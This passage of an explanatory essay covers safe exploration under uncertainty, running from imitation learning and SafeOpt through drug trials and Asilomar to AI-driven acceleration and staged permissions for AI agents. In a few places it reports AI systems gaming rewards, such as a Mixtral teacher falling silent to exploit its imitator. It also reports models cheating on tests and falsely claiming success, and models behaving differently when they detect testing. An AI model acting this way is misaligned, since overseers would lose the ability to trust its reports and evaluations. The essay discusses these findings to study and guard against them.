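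The theorem uses a construction much like the doomed copy in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, there is another that agrees with it until some event that has never happened, such as the first batch above 80 degrees. After that event, the second hypothesis predicts that she will do whatever brings the agent the most reward. Both fit her past behavior equally well, so if the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator has to give it about a millionth of the first one's weight. The agent can then switch to the reward-seeking plan for a total penalty of about ln(1,000,000), or 14, over the rest of its life. Showing the imitator more batches below 80 degrees doesn't increase that penalty.

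Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies were. A copy of Mixtral without this training wrote those replies and also served as the imitator. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the teacher's total divergence from the imitator was limited to 20 for the whole chat, it learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The teacher used most of the allowed divergence in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. With a limit of 10, it did the same less consistently.

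The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this sort would have such a silent teacher. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the one with a limit of 20 in 89 per cent of cases. The experiment shows that an agent can find a simple, odd behaviour to which an imitator still assigns some probability, and then stick to it with little penalty. It doesn't test a dangerous action or a truly new situation, and Mixtral imitates text in general rather than a person someone had chosen to trust.

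The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. Suppose three hypotheses give "open the valve" probabilities of 5, 1 and 0 per cent, and "wait" 95, 99 and 100 per cent. The imitator never opens the valve, waits 95 per cent of the time, and asks the person what to do the other 5 per cent. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An earlier theorem shows that the chance of asking shrinks to zero over time.

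Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator, and even a perfect one would still depend on the person's judgment. When it asks her about the batch at 81 degrees, she has no precedent for that batch either. If she would wrongly approve it, an agent that copies her may approve it too.

### Tired overseers and AI assistants

The off-switch game treats q as fixed, but overseeing an agent can make people worse at oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who face constant requests for approval stop looking closely at what they approve. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator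 gets for when it fails.

In the example, asking an overseer who approves everything is worth 0.4, the same as acting alone. Overseers seem more likely to approve everything when the work is unfamiliar. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a new language. They suggest building in deliberate pauses, rotating overseers and giving people regular practice at the work. An agent could also ask less often, but the guarantees in the mentor theorems depend on the agent asking a great deal.

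An overseer who can't keep up may turn to other AI systems for help judging a plan. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a case of this, in which AI agents do the research used to decide whether a more capable AI is safe to release. They argue that people could end up confident in a safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

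Their main concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. An AI trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice but keeps making the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that few human researchers would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the system under test that it is being tested. Later, the agents may rely on concepts that no person can follow, and reviewers would then have no way to find the errors.

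Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, an idea that physicists abandoned after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict on a dangerous AI may leave no chance to correct it, and the same is true of any plan that people can't undo.

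The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, though it cites some evidence from models released in the first half of 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. The paper acknowledges that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that a new system is safe. Suppose each paper's findings are twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous, and that the odds start out even. Ten independent papers would bring the chance of danger down to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent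 chance of being false, and they show nothing if it is, the chance of danger is about

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

That is about 50 times as high, even if none of the papers contains a mistake of its own. Researchers have proposed ways to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if each smaller question is easier to judge, but they know of no method that reliably combines the answers when all of them could be wrong for the same reason.

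## Enlarging what the agent may do in small steps

Nobody has run the reactor at 90 degrees, so neither the agent nor its overseer has a precedent for it. They could create precedents by trying 81 degrees, then 82, and checking the results before each increase. If each step is small enough that the previous one is a good guide to it, the agent can move far from its starting point without ever doing something entirely new. Test pilots, doctors and biologists have worked this way for decades, and computer scientists have turned the idea into algorithms with proofs of safety.

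### Judging an action by its neighbours

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the most popular of these algorithms, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Every action has a safety score, which the agent can measure only by trying the action. An action is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. Sui and colleagues call exploring safely "a hopeless task" without further assumptions, because the agent wouldn't know where to start. They therefore assume that the agent knows at least one safe action and that the score changes no faster than a known rate L from one action to another.

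The agent may then try a new action x if it has already certified some action x′ for which

(score at x′) − L × (distance from x′ to x) ≥ h.

The left side is the lowest score that x could have. Suppose the reactor scores 10 at 80 degrees, the threshold is 2, and the score changes by at most 4 per degree. The score at 82 degrees is then at least 2, so the agent may take a step of up to 2 degrees. If it tries 82 and measures 6, it may go one degree further, because 6 − 4 × 1 = 2. If it measures 2, it has to stop there.

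Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt uses the lowest score that is still plausible. If the reading of 10 could be off by 1, the first step shrinks to (9 − 2)/4 = 1.75 degrees. Measuring again reduces the uncertainty and lets the agent go further. Among the certified actions that might be the best or might help certify new ones, the agent tries the one whose score it is least sure about.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as she likes, the agent never tries an unsafe action and eventually finds nearly the best action it can reach by certified steps. It may miss a better action that those steps can't reach. If the reactor were unsafe between 90 and 95 degrees but worked best at 100, the agent would never try 100.

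An agent that moves around can also get stuck in a safe place, as a rover could at the bottom of a crater whose walls are too steep to climb. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore lets the agent enter a new place only if the place is safe and the agent can both reach it and get back through safe places. Standard learning theory assumes that an agent can always recover, whereas this agent checks before it moves. To check, it must already know where each move leads, so it only has to learn how safe each place is.

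*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents a much faster version of the method, tested on artificial grids and on real terrain data from Mars. It found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method and never entered an unsafe one. It still relies on the same assumptions: a map, a safe place to start and a known maximum slope.

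### The assumed slope is the danger prior

Now suppose that the reactor's score really falls by 2 per degree up to 81.5 degrees, and by 20 per degree after that. The agent, which still assumes a maximum slope of 4, may go straight to 82. The true score there is

10 − 2 × 1.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −3,

far below the threshold of 2. Stopping on the way wouldn't have warned the agent. At 81.5 degrees it would have measured a comfortable 7, with a gentle slope behind it, and concluded that it could safely go another 1.25 degrees.

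An agent that assumed a maximum slope of 20 would have been safe. With exact measurements, its first step could be no longer than 0.4 degrees. It would pass 81.5 on its fifth step, find that the score had dropped to about 4, and stop at 81.75, where the score is exactly 2. But this caution slows the agent down if there is no drop. If the slope is 2 all the way, an agent that assumes a maximum of 4 reaches 83.5 degrees in three steps, while one that assumes 20 needs twenty. An agent that thinks the score could collapse over any distance, however short, can't move at all.

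The assumed slope is therefore the agent's danger prior. The agent is too bold if the slope is set too low and too timid if it is set too high. Plaut and colleagues' agent also relied on a limit of this kind but didn't need to know its value, because it could ask a mentor whenever a state looked unfamiliar. SafeOpt has no mentor, so the designer has to supply the value.

Measuring the slope first doesn't solve the problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent can estimate the slope only by trying actions, and those actions already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of engineering uses, says that finding an upper limit on the slope "is not trivial" and suggests using a simulation. This is sensible for a robot arm, but a simulation contains only the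 hazards its programmers put in.

Besides a limit on the slope, SafeOpt also needs an estimate of how far off its measurements and predictions might be, and that estimate can be wrong too. Formulas backed by a proof often give margins so wide that the agent can hardly move, so engineers usually replace them with a rule of thumb. Fiedler and colleagues tested a common rule of thumb by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated problem. They gave it a correct limit on the slope, 10 per cent above the steepest part of the curve, but it still tried something unsafe in 2,862 of the runs.

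Fiedler and colleagues offer versions that keep their guarantees, including one that needs only limits on the slope and the measurement error. Every version still needs some assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that nobody can certify any course of action as safe without some assumption about how the unknown world is structured.

### Test flights, drug trials and altered bacteria

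People who expand what they do in small steps usually rely on a theory, animal tests or warning signs to estimate how much the danger rises with each step.

Pilots first fly a new aircraft slowly and at moderate height, then extend the range of speeds and altitudes a little at a time. One danger is flutter, in which the air feeds energy into a vibrating wing until the wing breaks. At each new speed the crew makes the wing vibrate and measures the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. Suppose the damping is 5 per cent at 300 knots, 4 per cent at 320 and 3 per cent at 340. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 400 knots, so the engineers know roughly where flutter would start before the aircraft gets near that speed.

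Small steps are informative here because the damping falls before anything breaks. The engineers see the result of each step within seconds, and the pilot can slow down again. The engineers can also compare each measurement with calculations and wind-tunnel results. They need this comparison because in some designs the damping stays adequate until just below the critical speed and then drops sharply, so a crew that only extrapolated from its own flights would get almost no warning.

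Drug developers increase both the dose of a new drug and the number of people who take it. The first trial usually involves 20 to 100 people, and later ones hundreds or thousands. Researchers often set the first dose at a tenth or less of the human equivalent of a dose that did not harm animals. They raise it gradually and watch for mild side effects, which often appear at lower doses than serious ones.

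In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The dose was a five-hundredth of one that monkeys had tolerated, so the step looked tiny. All six men became critically ill within hours but survived. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the molecule that the antibody acts on. Moving from monkeys to humans had sharply increased the danger, and dividing the dose by 500 was not enough to offset it.

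The timing made the accident worse. The volunteers received the drug about ten minutes apart, but the first symptoms took around an hour to appear, and by then all six had been injected. Waiting a few hours after the first man would probably have spared the other five, and regulators now advise such gaps. The problem was that the researchers took each step before they could see the result of the last one, not that the steps were too large.

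Biologists faced a harder case in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes from one organism to another. Nobody knew whether a bacterium with foreign genes might spread a new disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk. The least risky experiments needed only ordinary good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside. Scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments.

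The weakened bacteria made mistakes easier to undo, since an escaped colony should die out. They did not by themselves show whether the experiments were dangerous, because a year without accidents in a sealed laboratory is weak evidence about what would happen outside it. Direct tests gave better evidence. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The US National Institutes of Health had turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

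It is hard to say how much harm the Asilomar rules prevented, though they are often called a success. The feared epidemics may never have been possible. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 appeal and later regretted it. In terms of the algorithm, the biologists started by assuming a very steep slope and lowered their estimate as evidence came in. If the true slope was gentle all along, they lost a few years of some kinds of research.

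### Damage that builds up or cannot be undone

SafeOpt treats each action's score as fixed, however often the agent repeats the action. But many real dangers build up with repetition. The Comet, the first jet airliner, passed its flight tests and went into service in 1952. Two Comets broke apart in the air in 1954, one after about 1,290 pressurised flights and the other after about 900. Every flight had stretched the cabin slightly and weakened the metal. No flight was a bigger step than the one before, and a pilot could have extended the range of speeds in careful steps without learning that the metal was weakening.

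CFCs built up similarly. Each leaking refrigerator added a harmless amount of gas, and nearly all of it stayed in the atmosphere. An agent can guard against this by scoring the running total instead of the latest action, but it first has to know which total matters, and in 1930 nobody would have thought to track chlorine in the stratosphere.

Small risks also add up over many steps. SafeOpt accounts for this by having the designer set a single failure probability for the whole run. Government agencies and companies tend to judge one proposal at a time and rarely have anyone whose job is to add up the risks they have already accepted.

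Comparing each step only with the one before it causes a related problem. If each new version of a product is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than its predecessor, the seventh replacement could be nearly twice as risky as the original. SafeOpt avoids this because its threshold stays at 2 however far the agent has gone.

Taking small steps is also possible only when a change can be divided into them. An engineer can run a reactor half a degree hotter and turn it down again. But creating a mirror-image bacterium requires a large step, from molecules that don't reproduce to a living cell that does, however carefully researchers prepare for it.

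### When the next step comes before the harm

An action's latency is the time between the action and the first visible sign of its harm. Small steps are informative only if the agent waits at least that long between them. The TGN1412 researchers needed to wait a few hours, but about 44 years passed between the first CFCs and Molina and Rowland's warning.

Suppose one new technology a year comes into wide use, and any serious harm takes 44 years to show. At any moment 44 technologies are in use that people cannot yet have assessed by experience: this year's, last year's and so on back. If the pace rises to ten a year and harm takes as long as before to appear, the number rises to 440. In general,

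technologies in use but not yet assessed = new technologies per year × years until harm shows.

If 1 in 100 technologies does serious harm, the chance that at least one of the 44 does is about 36 per cent. For 440 technologies, it is about 99 per cent.

A society that eventually adopts 1,000 technologies will meet about ten harmful ones at either pace, because a faster pace doesn't make any single technology more dangerous. But at the faster pace, it will have adopted many more before it can learn from its first mistake. If the first technology turns out to be harmful, people at the slower pace will have adopted 44 by the time they find out, and people at the faster pace will have adopted 440, perhaps including many that work in the same way.

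Faster research could shorten the latency too. The CFC warning took 44 years mostly because it required chemistry and instruments that nobody had in 1930. If that research also went ten times as fast, the 44 years would shrink to 4.4, and the number of unassessed technologies would be back at 44.

Other delays do not depend on the speed of research. Much of the harm from diethylstilboestrol, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, appeared only once the children had grown up. Better science might have predicted the harm but could not have made it appear sooner. Suppose that 30 of the 44 years are a delay of this sort, and that people need the other 14 to notice and understand the harm. If only the 14 years shrink tenfold, to 1.4, the latency is 31.4 years, and at ten technologies a year, 314 are unassessed.

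### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which would be more than a tenfold rise in the pace. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because it depends on the number of human researchers. They estimate that the total work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow at a rate closer to that of AI.

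One thought experiment shows what faster change would be like by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

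The comparison matters more because people would still think and talk at their usual speed. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude that learning by trial and error over a human lifetime, as institutions usually have, would be too slow. They expect large benefits from faster progress, including much longer healthy lives, and don't claim that it would be worse overall.

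They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers there can work by reasoning and simulation. Drug development would speed up less, because trials take time. Slow experiments would act as a partial brake, since the fields they hold back are often those where harm is slow to appear. That brake wouldn't apply to a product that could be designed by simulation and sold without a trial.

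So far the evidence of acceleration comes mainly from AI research itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate.

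If a harm from today's AI agents takes two years to show, the time horizon will have doubled between six and seven times by then. Developers would learn about the problem when their agents were handling tasks about 100 times as long.

The models improve more slowly at work that is hard to score. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to test a new technology for is a similar task. If AI improves faster at inventing technologies than at deciding what to test them for, the pace will rise more than the latency falls.

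METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

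Doubling the pace of work at an AI company is well short of a tenfold increase, and it does not yet mean faster progress in chemistry or medicine. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the pace later, though it hasn't prevented the doubling so far.

### Giving AI agents more freedom in stages

Developers already expand what AI agents may do in small steps. A new agent may start in a sandbox, a closed copy of the systems it will work on, with access only to what its task requires. Later it may act on the real systems if a person approves each action, and later still people may check only a sample of its actions. Each stage is supposed to provide the evidence for moving to the next.

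Enlarging what an agent may do in small steps works well for many faults. An agent that misreads dates will misread them in the sandbox too, where a developer can find and fix the fault. The method is less reliable for faults that appear only when the agent has more freedom. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't lose money from one, however long it runs. Developers can't use that record to put a limit on the risk on its first day with an account unless they know how much its behaviour may change when it gets one.

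Testing can also affect the result, because some language models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas a reactor behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Supervised and unsupervised work might then look almost identical in everything the developer measures but differ greatly in safety. Like the drop at 81.5 degrees, this change would be sudden, but it would occur exactly where the measurements stop.

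The agent also changes. A company that spends a year widening an agent's permissions will probably replace the underlying model during that time. The record then covers only the old model, and applying it to the new one requires another assumption about the slope, this time from one model to the next.

Several AI companies' safety frameworks deal with this by setting capability thresholds beyond which a model needs a closer look or stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

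In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to use a rate of progress as a threshold. People can measure a rate only over a period, so by the time they agree that the rate has doubled, it has been that high for months. The policy partly allows for this by counting expected progress as well as observed progress.

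### Whether to slow down

If latency can't be shortened enough, the other way to keep steps informative is to take them less often. The main argument for this is that a delay loses a limited amount of value, while an irreversible mistake loses everything that would have followed. Suppose a technology would make every year a tenth better, so that delaying it by a year loses a tenth of a year's value. If a permanent catastrophe would take away 1,000 good years, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. Someone who counts only the next 40 years would want a reduction of more than 1 in 400.

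This calculation leaves out dangers that the technology would remove. Suppose it would also protect people from pandemics, and that each year without it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that causes the same permanent loss. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the technology's own risk by at least about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times as much as before. Since delay can also do serious harm, the strong precautionary principle would forbid delay as well as every other option.

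The benefits are also more concrete than "a tenth of a year". Around 60 million people die every year, and a cure that comes a year late cannot help the people it would have saved during that year. A rule that kept CFCs off the market for 44 years would have protected the ozone layer, but the older refrigerants would have kept poisoning people unless someone had found another replacement.

Rivals can also discourage a developer from stopping. If ten developers each introduce one technology a year and the most careful one stops, the number of unassessed technologies eventually falls from 440 to 396, and the remaining nine developers are less careful on average than the original ten. A developer who believes this may decide that staying in the race is the responsible choice. The others may decide the same, even though all of them would prefer a slower race.

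This is an argument for slowing down together, not against slowing down. The 1974 pause on gene transfer held because few laboratories could do the experiments, they published their work, and most of them depended on public money. AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, but they keep much of their work secret and compete for enormous sums. Mowshowitz points out that the companies could still choose to stop, or others could stop them. Neither looks easy, and a pause that only some countries observed would have the same problem as a pause by one developer.

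Slowing everything down equally would be wasteful, because latency differs so much between technologies. A company that changes how its software displays a page may discover a mistake within hours and can reverse it the same day, so a long wait would add almost nothing. People can't so quickly detect and undo the harm from a gas that stays in the air for a century or an organism that reproduces. Screening for persistence, as the European Environment Agency suggested, would help assessors spot such cases. They could then let quickly reversible changes go ahead at whatever speed AI makes possible and keep the long waits for the rest.
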